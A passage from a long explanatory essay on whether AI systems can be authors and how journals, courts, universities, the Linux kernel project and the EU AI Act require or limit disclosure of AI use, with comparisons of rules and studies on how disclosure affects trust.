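Computer scientists don't have to meet ICMJE's criteria, but the paper is a good test of them.

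1. Contribution to the conception, design or analysis. Astra plainly passes. The three people chose the problem and set the AI to work on it, but the problem was already famous, and by their own account they added few ideas. They pass only if checking a proof counts as analysis.
2. Drafting or critical review. The people pass easily, because simplifying a proof means going through it critically. Astra probably passes too, since they began from what it had produced.
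3. Final approval. The people pass. Astra could produce the words "I approve", but, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out, approval is meant to hold someone accountable for the research.
4. Accountability for all aspects of the work. The people do better here than most co-authors of large papers, having verified the whole argument. Astra can explain a step to anyone who asks, but it cannot agree to bear the consequences of an error.

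On a strict reading, the paper has no author, because the AI fails the last two criteria and the people arguably fail the first. The obvious fix is to count verification as a substantial contribution, which seems right because checking a new proof of this kind is skilled work. But the byline would then mean that these three people checked the proof and will answer for it, while many readers would still assume they thought of it.

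Khanna, Putterman and Song did much to prevent that misunderstanding, but other statements are vaguer. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, credits two versions of Astra in an acknowledgement for help with "the development of some proofs" and with drafting. A reader can't tell which proofs they helped with, or how much. The researchers did release files for parts of the work in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so a reader has less need to trust whoever found it.

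### OpenAI's withdrawn preprints

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics preprints on 372 problems, produced by an internal AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI put a notice on each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors.

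So OpenAI issued the correction quickly, when, as far as Aaronson (2026) could tell in *Shtetl-Optimized*, humans had understood almost none of the proofs. It was accountable in ICMJE's narrow sense because it saw that someone dealt with the error, even though perhaps nobody was then answerable in Levy's sense. It could do this because it has a reputation to protect and will still exist when the next error turns up.

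One of the preprints proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a Lean file certifies the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had worked towards that proof for many years, but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra what one of the paper's main components was supposed to guarantee, it gave her reasonable claims, combined from all over the paper. Astra's answer weakens Mirończuk's claim that AI cannot defend what it writes, but not his point that it cannot bear responsibility. Moshkovitz also complained that the citations were "often irrelevant and confusing", which Lean does not check.

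### Who would answer for an AI author?

Opponents of AI authorship say that no one can punish an AI system. A one-year ban from arXiv would hurt a physicist, but a ban on the AI model Astra would hurt everyone who had used it properly and not the model itself. They add that readers could not question the system years later. Developers retire models, and even a model still in service has no record of how it wrote a particular paper unless someone kept one.

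Human authors also die, forget their work or leave science, and journals keep their names on the papers. A co-author or university can usually still answer questions. Readers need at least one party who can be reached and has something to lose, and listing an AI alongside a person still meets that need. Levy's own article ends by naming him as its "guarantor", the person responsible for the overall content. A journal could list an AI system as an author for its contribution and name a human guarantor for the whole paper.

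The worry that naming AI as an author dilutes responsibility is harder to dismiss. In the invented case, the co-author assumed that the analyst had checked the references. If the cover had also named the drafting tool, each of them might have felt a little less responsible, and the tool could not have taken on that responsibility. Nobody seems to have tested this. AI wrote most of the Agents4Science papers by design, so their bad references are little evidence of the effect of listing it as first author.

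Readers also learn less from an AI's name than from a person's. "Astra" could appear on thousands of papers that share no subject, method or standard of checking. At Agents4Science, 27% of the accepted papers credited more than one model.

### A contributor statement

Many journals ask authors to state who did what, using a standard list of roles called CRediT. Braun has proposed a version for AI, called CRediT-AI, which the Austrian institute IHS summarises in *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*. Authors would specify where AI had shaped their contributions, while people would remain responsible for the claims. Bianchi and colleagues also want journals to adopt a detailed checklist like the one they used, which suggests that supporters of AI authorship care at least as much about recording how AI was used as about naming it as an author.

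Such a statement would give both sides most of what they ask for. For the spanning-tree paper, it would credit Astra with the main ideas and the three people with verification and simplification, which is far more informative than a fourth name. It would also give opponents a person to hold to account for every part. It would not fully solve false credit, since a hiring committee that counts papers won't read it. It also depends on authors knowing and telling the truth, and the wildlife disease article's co-authors would have signed an inaccurate statement in good faith.

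The statement would be more useful if it had to name the person who checked the result of each task given to AI. For the consulting report, the entry for the evidence chapter would list the drafting tool as the source of the references, and the firm would have had to find someone willing to be named as having checked them.

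## The view that AI use must be disclosed

People can sign a work and take responsibility for everything in it without saying how they produced it. Supporters of disclosure object that a signature helps nobody until an error comes to light. They think readers, other researchers and investigators can do more with a work if they know which parts came from AI.

### What disclosure is for

Paul Crampton, chief justice of Canada's Federal Court until October 2025, explained the court's disclosure rule to Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. The judges wanted the opposing side to know about AI use so that it "could maybe pay more attention" to the citations and evidence. This works well in a lawsuit, where the opponent has a strong motive to look for mistakes. A journal's reviewers have less motive and less time, but a disclosure statement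 could still help them decide what to check. If the consulting report in the invented case had disclosed that an AI tool drafted the evidence chapter and supplied its references, the outside academic might have run those references through a checker.

A warning that AI was used becomes less useful as AI use spreads. Crampton said that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. If all of those lawyers wrote "AI was used" on every filing, their opponents would again have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. To be of much use, the statement has to identify which parts the AI worked on. The absence of a statement can also mislead, because a reader may check a text less carefully when its author used AI but didn't disclose it.

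Researchers also need disclosure so that they can repeat one another's work. A team might use a language model to sort 5,000 patient records by the reason for readmission. Anyone repeating the study must know the model, its version and the team's instructions, since another model would sort some records differently. Even then, exact repetition may be impossible, because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. But a reader who knows that a model did the sorting can ask for a sample and check it by hand. This argument hardly applies to prose, since nobody needs to reproduce the drafting of a discussion section.

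Disclosure also helps whoever has to correct an error. When the health authority learns that the follow-up trial never took place, it needs to know what else might be wrong. If the report had stated that AI drafted only the evidence chapter, the authority could recheck the other 59 references and any costings that rely on the 12% figure. Without a statement, it must recheck the whole report or take the firm's word.

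Some judges already ask for records of AI use. In May 2025 a judge of the Federal Court of Canada ordered a party to produce a copy of a decision it had cited and, if it had used AI to draft its motion, to address the court's notice on AI. *Oneto v. Watson* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes a judge's standing order that requires lawyers to keep every prompt they give a generative AI tool, in case the records become relevant.

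Saved prompts are probably better evidence of AI use than a statement the signer writes at the end. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people wrote and generated ideas with and without AI. A week later they often misremembered whether an idea or sentence was their own or the AI's, and those who had combined their own work with the AI's did worst. Many papers take a year or more to write, so the final statement may rely on much older memories.

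### What journals require

ICMJE wants journals to ask all authors at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who did must describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the work itself.

Journals disagree most about whether authors must disclose using AI to polish their English. Ahmetoglu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers and found that authors typically need not disclose minor help with grammar, style or basic editing, but must disclose AI-generated text, code, figures or ideas. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, is stricter. Its *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires authors to declare even language editing, and its journals may retract an article if they discover undisclosed AI use after publication. Editors can also ask for the author's prompts and the tool's outputs, and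 may reject a submission if the author can't supply them. An author who used a chatbot only to fix a few sentences could therefore face rejection for not saving the conversation.

The American Association for Cancer Research's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* let researchers use AI to revise or translate their own writing in a conference abstract without disclosing it. If AI produced new text, they must say so in a sentence at the end of the abstract, and if they used AI in the study, they must describe this under Methods. Abstracts are limited to 3,100 characters, so honest authors have slightly less room to describe their research, and the guidelines state no penalty for leaving the sentence out.

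The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and a family of specialist medical journals, went beyond disclosure in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), its authors may no longer use AI at all to:

- generate or format references, for which the editors recommend ordinary reference managers;
- draft opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments;
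- create or alter clinical images, illustrations, video or audio, unless this is part of the research method and the authors disclose it;
- help write their replies to reviewers and editors.

Reviewers may not enter a manuscript into an outside AI tool either, because doing so breaches confidentiality.

Authors may use AI in other ways if they disclose it. If they use it for drafting, literature searches or translation, the Acknowledgment section must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where they used it. They must also confirm that they take full responsibility for the result. They do not need to disclose spelling and grammar checks. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the editors' explanation that authors are responsible for the accuracy of all content, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely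 by humans".

The bans make sense because a disclosure that AI compiled the references would leave every reader to look them up, which the author could have done once for everyone. A disclosure that AI helped to draft the discussion is more useful, since readers can then weigh its claims with care. RheumNow reports that the journals' editors have seen more submissions with fabricated references, and a surge of letters and opinion pieces, often from people without expertise in the topic.

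The lead author of the wildlife disease article would have broken the ban on formatting by asking ChatGPT to tidy a correct reference list, before any harm was done. But editors would find out only if the tool made a mistake. So in practice the ban, like arXiv's, will be enforced against authors whose lists contain errors, and its effect on everyone else will depend mainly on whether they read and follow the instructions.

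RheumNow's summary includes its own disclosure that the author "used AI to research and organize this content" and takes responsibility for its accuracy. A careful reader will take that as a reason to check the details against JAMA's own instructions before submitting a paper, which is how Crampton hoped disclosure would work. The disclosure would be more helpful if the author had stated whether they had already checked those details.

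### What courts require

The Federal Court of Canada's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content to declare it in the first paragraph, where they can also name the paragraphs concerned. The duty applies when the AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". A lawyer who pastes in three paragraphs by Claude must therefore declare them, but a lawyer who writes the paragraphs, asks Claude to criticise them and makes the changes by hand need not.

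This test is sensible in clear cases but unreliable in borderline ones. A lawyer who types out Claude's suggestions one at a time may end up with much the same paragraph, and the same errors, as a lawyer who pastes in a rewritten version. Only the second clearly has to declare the AI use, even though the risk of citing a fabricated case depends on whether the lawyer looked it up, not on who typed it.

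The judges thought lawyers' existing professional duties weren't enough because people who represent themselves don't have those duties, and it would be unfair to impose special rules about AI on them alone. They also promised that a declaration will not, by itself, count against the person who makes it. That promise covers only the court, so opposing lawyers can still treat a declaration as a sign of weakness and search the declared paragraphs for errors, which is the purpose Crampton gave for declarations.

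The 2024 notice set no penalty for failing to disclose AI use. Reingold and Burns, of the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, report that the court's practice guidelines of June 2025 warned of consequences for parties and their lawyers. That month a judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for not disclosing AI use, and Crampton threatened others with larger sums and contempt proceedings. The court discovered the undisclosed use only because the document cited two cases that did not exist. Someone who uses AI secretly and checks the citations well runs almost no risk of being caught, so the penalty for nondisclosure mostly adds to the penalty for not checking.

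*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, requires everyone who appears before one of its judges to certify in every filing either that they used no generative AI or that a person has reviewed what it drafted. Anyone can therefore see the breach when a certificate is missing, and a person who certifies falsely has signed a lie. The drawback is that people who never use AI must also certify this in every filing.

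The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California, in San Diego, uses a separate form, the *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026). Filers name the AI program and certify that they checked the document using printed law reports, traditional databases or "other reliable means outside of AI", so a lawyer can't comply by asking one chatbot to check another. The exemptions are less strict. They typically cover paraphrasing tools and "text polishers", many of which now run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot and can alter a quotation just as easily.

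### Florida tries disclosure and drops it

Miami-Dade County's courts had two disclosure rules in five months. The Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), issued on 15 January, applied to "any generative artificial intelligence tool" that a filer used to prepare a document. Read literally, it covered a lawyer who asked ChatGPT to explain a statute and then wrote the motion alone.

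The judges evidently didn't mean that. Benjamin, in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, a county judge's guide for local lawyers, offered a rule of thumb: disclose a tool that creates new content, but not one that only checks or reformats what exists. KeyCite and Shepard's, which check whether a case is still good law, needed no disclosure, while the AI features of the same companies' databases did if they drafted or significantly revised a filing. Word's spell-checker was exempt, and Microsoft 365 Copilot was not. (Benjamin's guide ends with a disclosure that he used AI to prepare it and independently checked its claims and citations.)

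On 19 May the chief judge replaced the order with the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The new order applied only where AI had drafted or generated content in the filing, and it exempted routine research, citation checks and edits for grammar, spelling or clarity. It also required a fuller promise from filers that they had read and verified every citation, and every quotation, fact and piece of legal analysis that the AI had drafted.

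Nine days later, the Supreme Court of Florida ended local disclosure orders with *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), which has barred the state's courts from requiring disclosure of AI use since 15 June. The justices called the orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objected to the patchwork of duties they had created.

The Supreme Court of Florida relied instead on a rule it adopted the same day, under which signers vouch for the authorities they cite. *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* sets out penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule covers cases that a lawyer misremembered as well as those that a chatbot invented, and nobody has to decide whether using Copilot counts as using AI. But the opposing side no longer gets a warning that a model wrote a filing, because all filings now carry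 the same promise.

Canadian courts differ on whether filers must disclose AI use. Mach (2026), in *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, counts 21 courts with guidance for lawyers and litigants. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench has required filers since 2023 to state how they used AI. British Columbia's Provincial Court requires an answer only when a judge asks, and may respond to a refusal with costs, dismissal or contempt proceedings. Saskatchewan's Court of King's Bench simply makes whoever files a document responsible for its accuracy. Requiring disclosure only on request spares honest filers the paperwork and still gives a suspicious judge the information, but it doesn't help an opponent who has no reason yet to be suspicious.

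### Universities and workplaces

University teachers often decide whether students may use AI at all before disclosure comes up. University College London introduced three categories of assessment in 2023. Students may not use AI in the first, may use it as an assistant in the second, and use it as an integral part of the task in the third. The University of Sydney moved in 2025 towards allowing AI in all unsupervised coursework, provided students acknowledge it, because staff could not reliably enforce a ban.

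ETH Zurich leaves more to the supervisor. Its declaration of originality, which students sign when they hand in a thesis or other written work, has offered three options: the student used no generative AI, used it and cited it, or used it and agreed with the supervisor not to cite it. The last option is reasonable if only the supervisor's reading matters, but less so for a doctoral thesis, which will have other readers who don't know about the AI use.

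Such declarations cover students. Staff who publish research also have to meet the journal's rules, which may conflict with local practice. If a supervisor let a doctoral student leave AI language editing uncited, the student would still have to declare it when publishing the thesis chapter as a Royal Society article.

Employers tend to control which AI tools their staff use and how the output is checked, and less often require a statement on each piece of work. The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 to treat anything that generative AI produces as unvetted source material, which is a rule about verification. Canada's Federal Court promised in its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) not to use AI in making its judgments without consulting the public, and has announced that its translators now use AI tools. From this institution-wide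 disclosure, readers of a translated judgment can learn that AI may have been involved, but not which sentences it produced. According to Mach, British Columbia's Court of Appeal bars its law clerks from using generative AI to support judicial work, except in a few cases such as reading the summaries on a public legal database, which they may not cite.

Under the rules of the Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, developers who use AI to help with a change should add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. They must also attach a "Signed-off-by" line to each change they submit, certifying that they have the right to contribute the code. Only a person can add that line, and that person must review all the AI's code and take full responsibility for it.

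This label provides the kind of record that supporters of disclosure want. The project stores every change permanently with its description, so a maintainer who traces a bug to code from one model can search for everything else written with the same version. Few journals could do that with free-text disclosure statements. The label doesn't cover ordinary tools such as compilers and text editors, so it doesn't appear on every change.

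A consultancy's contract usually determines what it must tell the client about its use of AI. The health authority could have asked for a clause requiring the firm to identify AI-drafted chapters. If it didn't ask, the firm would not have to disclose its use of AI unless a law required it.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a disclosure law, with a large exception. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires "deployers" to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. They must tell readers clearly, at the latest when readers first encounter the text. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

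The duty to disclose does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper need not label an AI-drafted story if its editor reads the story and takes responsibility for it, but a website that publishes hundreds of unread AI articles must label them all. There is a separate exception for uses that the law authorises in fighting crime.

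The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, including its rules for high-risk systems, but not Article 50(4).

Legislators in effect allowed publishers to replace disclosure with accountability. This serves readers well if the review is thorough, because they gain more from a checked text than from a label. But Article 50(4) does not say how thorough the review must be. If the firm in the invented case worked in the EU, its report would probably count as text on a matter of public interest, since it concerns how a public body should care for elderly patients. The firm published the report as its own after a supervisor had read it, so it could plausibly claim the exception even though the report still contained the fabricated trial. A regulator might reply that reading for argument and tone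 isn't a review of the content, and the courts may have to decide.

### How a structured statement works

Most people who must disclose AI use in work they sign get little help deciding what to write. Ahmetoglu and colleagues interviewed 11 academics, eight of whom had never written an AI statement. A professor of sport and health said that it "would never cross my mind" to declare help with language, then recalled having asked AI for catchy titles. A mathematician questioned the purpose of the statements, since nobody could catch an author who left one out.

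The researchers built an online form called DAISY (Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research), partly to prompt that kind of recall. Authors rate the AI's support for each of six activities as none, low, medium or high, and can add a short note on what it did and where. Other fields cover the tools and versions, the data authors gave them, any safeguards, how people reviewed the output, and the authors' responsibility for the final content. DAISY turns the answers into a statement that authors can edit.

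Ahmetoglu and colleagues then asked 31 academics to write statements about one of their own papers, with and without the form. The statements written with DAISY were 127 characters longer on average, roughly one extra sentence, and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Participants preferred the version they could edit and felt no less comfortable with the result. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, and the statements were written for practice, with no editor or reviewer to judge them. The study measured how much people reported, but nobody could check whether it was true.

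A candid analyst might have filled in the form for the consulting report's evidence chapter as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ideation and brainstorming | Low (suggested an outline) |
| Coding assistance | None |
| Analytical support | Medium (supplied the 12% readmissions figure) |
| Writing and drafting | High (first draft of the whole chapter, with all 60 references) |
| Figures and tables | None |
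| Language editing and proofreading | Medium (whole chapter) |
| Tools | The firm's AI drafting tool, with its version number |
| Data shared with the tool | The health authority's brief; no patient records |
| Safeguards | None |
| Human review | The analyst read the chapter and thought the reference list looked right. Nobody looked up the references. |
| Responsibility | The two named authors take full responsibility for the content. |

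No firm would send a client the entry under "human review". An analyst who had to write it would almost certainly run the list through a checker first, so as to write a better entry. This is the most plausible way for a disclosure rule to prevent an error, and it depends on the human review row. The other rows describe the AI's work accurately, but filling them in would not lead the analyst to remove the fake trial.

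The review field is open-ended, so the analyst could write "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content", which is true if reading counts as reviewing. The San Diego bankruptcy form is stricter because filers must certify that they checked accuracy by means other than AI. A version for consultants could ask who looked up each reference, and where.

### Where the sectors agree and differ

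University rules change too much between assignments to fit the comparison below, and the JAMA Network's entries follow RheumNow's summary.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | Where the statement goes | What is exempt | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Authors | Use of AI to produce the work | Cover letter and the work itself | Nothing listed | Corrective action; may count as misconduct |
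| Royal Society | Authors | Any use, including language editing | The published article | Research about AI that contains no AI-generated content | Possible retraction |
| AACR, abstracts | Authors | Use in the study, or new text | Methods, or a closing sentence | Revising or translating the author's own text | None stated |
| JAMA Network, 2026 | Authors | Research, data graphics, drafting, literature search, translation | Methods, figure legend or Acknowledgment | Grammar and spelling checks | None in the summary |
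| Federal Court of Canada | Lawyers, parties and interveners | AI content, where AI acts like a co-author | First paragraph | Suggestions that a person considers and carries out by hand | Costs or contempt proceedings |
| U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California | Lawyers and parties | Content created by prompting AI | Separate form | Usually spelling, grammar, paraphrasing and polishing tools | None on the form |
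| Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida, until 15 June 2026 | Lawyers and people representing themselves | AI-drafted content in the filing | End of the filing or above the signature | Routine research, citation checks, edits for grammar or clarity | From striking the filing to contempt and referral to the state bar |
| Linux kernel | Contributors | AI help with a change | "Assisted-by" line | Compilers, editors and similar tools | None stated |
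| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users of AI | AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | With the text, by the reader's first encounter | Reviewed text with an editorially responsible publisher | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Journals, courts and the Linux developers all hold the signer responsible whether or not AI helped, and none accepts disclosure as an excuse for an error. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings*, which came into force in September 2026, likewise makes parties "always responsible and accountable" for what they present. Most disclosure rules don't cover AI used for spelling and grammar, with the Royal Society's as the main exception.

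Disclosure statements have different readers in different sectors. A journal's statement stays with the article for any later reader, while one filed in court goes mainly to a judge and an opponent who will argue over the document within months. Courts therefore care more about which paragraphs AI wrote, and journals more about which model and version was used. An employer may want the information only for itself, in which case the client or the public never sees it.

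Penalties differ just as widely, from none to retraction, contempt or a multimillion-euro fine. The harshest are hard to apply, because a well-checked text gives no sign that its signer used AI without disclosing it. Florida's justices and the EU's legislators have, in different ways, accepted verification or review in place of disclosure, and JAMA's editors have banned the uses that they think disclosure can't make safe. The outcome for the consulting report's evidence chapter would depend almost entirely on the setting. Its writers would have to declare the tool to a Royal Society journal, could not have used it for the references in a JAMA journal, and might not have to tell the European public about it.

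## The view that disclosure should be narrow or voluntary

Critics of disclosure rules mostly accept that whoever signs a work is responsible for it, and many would still require disclosure when AI shapes a study's results. They object to having to report every use of AI, especially for polishing text. They argue that a general duty of accuracy already covers AI-assisted work, that readers learn little from being told only that AI was used, and that people who honestly disclose its use are trusted less.

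### A duty of accuracy that already covers AI

In December 2024, the Illinois Supreme Court announced a policy for the state's courts that advises against requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in a pleading. Chief Justice Mary Jane Theis said that "our current rules are sufficient to govern its use", according to Illinois Courts' *Illinois Supreme Court Announces Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One reason, according to Theis, Goffinet and Jakeway (2025) in *AI Task Force’s great work has Illinois Courts on leading edge*, is that spell-checkers, word prediction and legal research databases now run on AI, so people can't always separate AI from ordinary software. The task force that drafted the policy also didn't want to discourage useful tools. It concluded that judges can already deal with invented cases under the state's Rule 137, which makes people who sign a filing vouch that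 it has a basis in fact and law.

The policy is only guidance, and several Illinois judges still require disclosure, according to the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026).

Federal courts have a similar signature rule, Rule 11, and some federal judges now think it is enough. In May 2023 Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in northern Illinois, ordered anyone who used generative AI on a filing to say so and name the tool. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Judicial Order Related to Lawyer Use of Generative AI* reprints the order. Almost a year later he withdrew it as no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*. A standing order by another judge of the same court, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on the website of the U.S. District Court for the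 Northern District of Illinois, only reminds people who use AI, with or without a lawyer, that Rule 11 applies to them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered making lawyers certify that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its work, but decided against it. Its reason, according to Oliver Roberts in the National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), was that using AI doesn't excuse conduct the existing rules already punish.

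The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman objected to the Federal Court of Canada's declaration rule on the day the court first announced it in December 2023. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, Sookman (2023) sees no good reason for a declaration once a person has properly verified the text. He thinks a declaration could even mislead, presumably because readers may take it as a sign that nobody checked. He also complains that the duty covers any AI-generated part of a document, however small, and applies to affidavits and expert reports as well as legal argument. A lawyer would have to ask every witness and expert whether they had used a chatbot. The court's 2024 notice partly addresses these objections by limiting the duty to AI that acts like a co-author, but lawyers must still declare an AI-generated passage even if they have checked it line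 by line.

One objection to this view is that Rule 11 didn't stop the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* from filing invented cases. Ryan Walter, who wrote the National Law Review article on disclosure rules, answers that a lawyer who recklessly ignores Rule 11 will hardly be deterred by a second promise. He points out that courts and opponents in the United States caught more than 1,500 filings with AI-invented material in three years, over 650 of them in 2026 alone. These figures are weaker evidence against disclosure rules than they look, because lawyers' use of AI grew over the same period and the total doesn't separate courts that require disclosure from courts that don't.

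Walter's answer also applies better to reckless lawyers than to ignorant ones. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a case may sincerely believe they have complied with Rule 11, and a form that mentions AI could correct them. But a court can give that warning without asking for a disclosure. New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026, does this. It requires people who use AI on a filing to understand the tool's limits and make sure the filing cites no fictitious authority, but it doesn't require them to say that they used AI (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*).

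### What readers learn from a bare statement

Mohammad Hosseini, a research-ethics scholar at Northwestern University, and some of his co-authors used to support mandatory disclosure of AI help with writing. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) explain why they changed their minds in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*. They limit the argument to "writing assistance", by which they mean revising existing text to improve its grammar, style and readability. The argument does not cover using AI to write new paragraphs.

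Supporters of narrow or voluntary disclosure argue that a disclosure helps readers judge a paper's claims only if it identifies the sentences that AI changed, the tool and the prompts. Nobody keeps such records while writing, just as nobody notes each time they open a thesaurus. Authors will therefore write something like "ChatGPT was used to improve the readability of the text", which doesn't show a reviewer what to check. Supporters also reject the argument that AI tools deserve credit, because a writing tool that everyone uses becomes like the post office in a study that collects samples by mail, indispensable but not worth thanking. They add that journals can't enforce a duty to disclose, since nobody can reliably detect AI-edited prose.

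Evidence from computer science supports the complaint about empty statements. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026. Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code. A declaration that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work was missing from 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR statements. The conferences deserve some of the blame, since Mohapatra and Pruthi found that none of the four main computing societies tells authors which details a statement must contain. In biology, *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* reports that papers with a disclosure statement do not reliably share their code or data, even when the statement names the tool and its purpose.

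Hosseini and colleagues are less convincing when they claim that writing assistance and writing are easy to tell apart because AI "delivers what users request". ChatGPT spoiled the wildlife disease article's references when the lead author asked it only to format and update them. Hosseini and colleagues do add that authors must check revised text because it can contain new errors. But then readers of a lightly edited paper also depend on a check they can't see.

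### Three tiers of disclosure

A narrower rule needs a test for which uses count. Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, propose that disclosure should be mandatory only when the use of AI is both intentional and substantial. A use is intentional when someone employs AI directly for a specific purpose. It is substantial when the AI produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports the study's conclusions, or when it directly affects the content of the research or publication. In practice authors must disclose if they used AI to make decisions that directly affect the results, to generate content, data or images, or to analyse them. Mirończuk gives examples of the two lower tiers. With an example for the first, the scheme looks like this:

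- Mandatory: a team has a model sort patient records by reason for readmission, and the sorting determines the results.
- Optional: a researcher asks a chatbot to edit a paragraph, find references, brainstorm or comment on an idea.
- Unnecessary: a word processor suggests the end of a phrase, or a model runs unnoticed inside a larger system.

The scheme works well for research methods. It also handles the consulting report properly, where the tool drafted a whole chapter and so generated content.

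Resnik and Hosseini's scheme works less well for references. Suppose the analyst had written the chapter alone and asked the tool only to find a trial supporting a claim about follow-up clinics. That use is in the optional tier, although the tool could invent the trial just as easily. An author could argue that the invented trial is "evidence", which would make disclosure mandatory, but few people would realise this before they knew the trial was invented. Tidying a reference list would probably count as optional or unnecessary, although it ruined the wildlife article's list. The scheme sorts uses by how much they shape a paper's conclusions, not by how likely they are to introduce an error.

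Researchers seem to share this blind spot. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data and proposing hypotheses ranked near the top. Identifying relevant literature and formatting references ranked near the bottom, with disclosure rated rarely necessary. The average over all tasks was 2.95, close to the scale's midpoint. Respondents also thought disclosure less necessary when the author had closely supervised and verified the AI's output, which is Sookman's point about checked text.

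A compromise is to give editors and readers different information. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors always tell editors everything, and tell readers in proportion to the risk that AI influenced the science. It treats a mandatory statement about grammar checks as having little value for readers. Hosseini and colleagues want nearly the reverse for writing help. Authors could tick boxes such as "Grammar Check" when they submit a paper, but editors and reviewers would see the answers only after acceptance. They think reviewers may read a disclosure as a sign that the author's first language isn't English and mark the paper down. Telling editors everything at submission lets them investigate a suspicious reference sooner, but it risks prejudicing them against the paper.

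The International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations worldwide, is trying to write a global standard. The open issues listed in its July 2026 consultation included whether disclosure should be mandatory at all and which uses authors should disclose (International Science Council, 2026).

### Does disclosure punish honesty?

Hosseini and colleagues' worry about reviewers is part of a wider fear that disclosure will count against authors. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University suggest that authors don't disclose AI use partly because they expect harsher reviews, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, describes a dilemma for doctors who write in a second language. If they disclose that AI polished a manuscript, it may score lower,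 but if they don't use AI, a journal may wonder why someone with important data and awkward English didn't. Several experiments have tested whether the fear is justified.

Niszczota and Conway ran an early study in 2023, which Mirończuk summarises. They asked 402 American lay people to judge a researcher who had delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects, and expected the work to be less accurate and of lower quality. Each difference was large, at about 0.8 of a standard deviation. But the participants were not told whether the researcher had checked the result. Expecting worse work from a model was also reasonable in 2023, when even GPT-4 often invented references.

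The broadest evidence comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona, who ran thirteen experiments on many kinds of work. Students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust also fell among people who used AI often. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that neither rewording the disclosure nor making it voluntary prevented the drop. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

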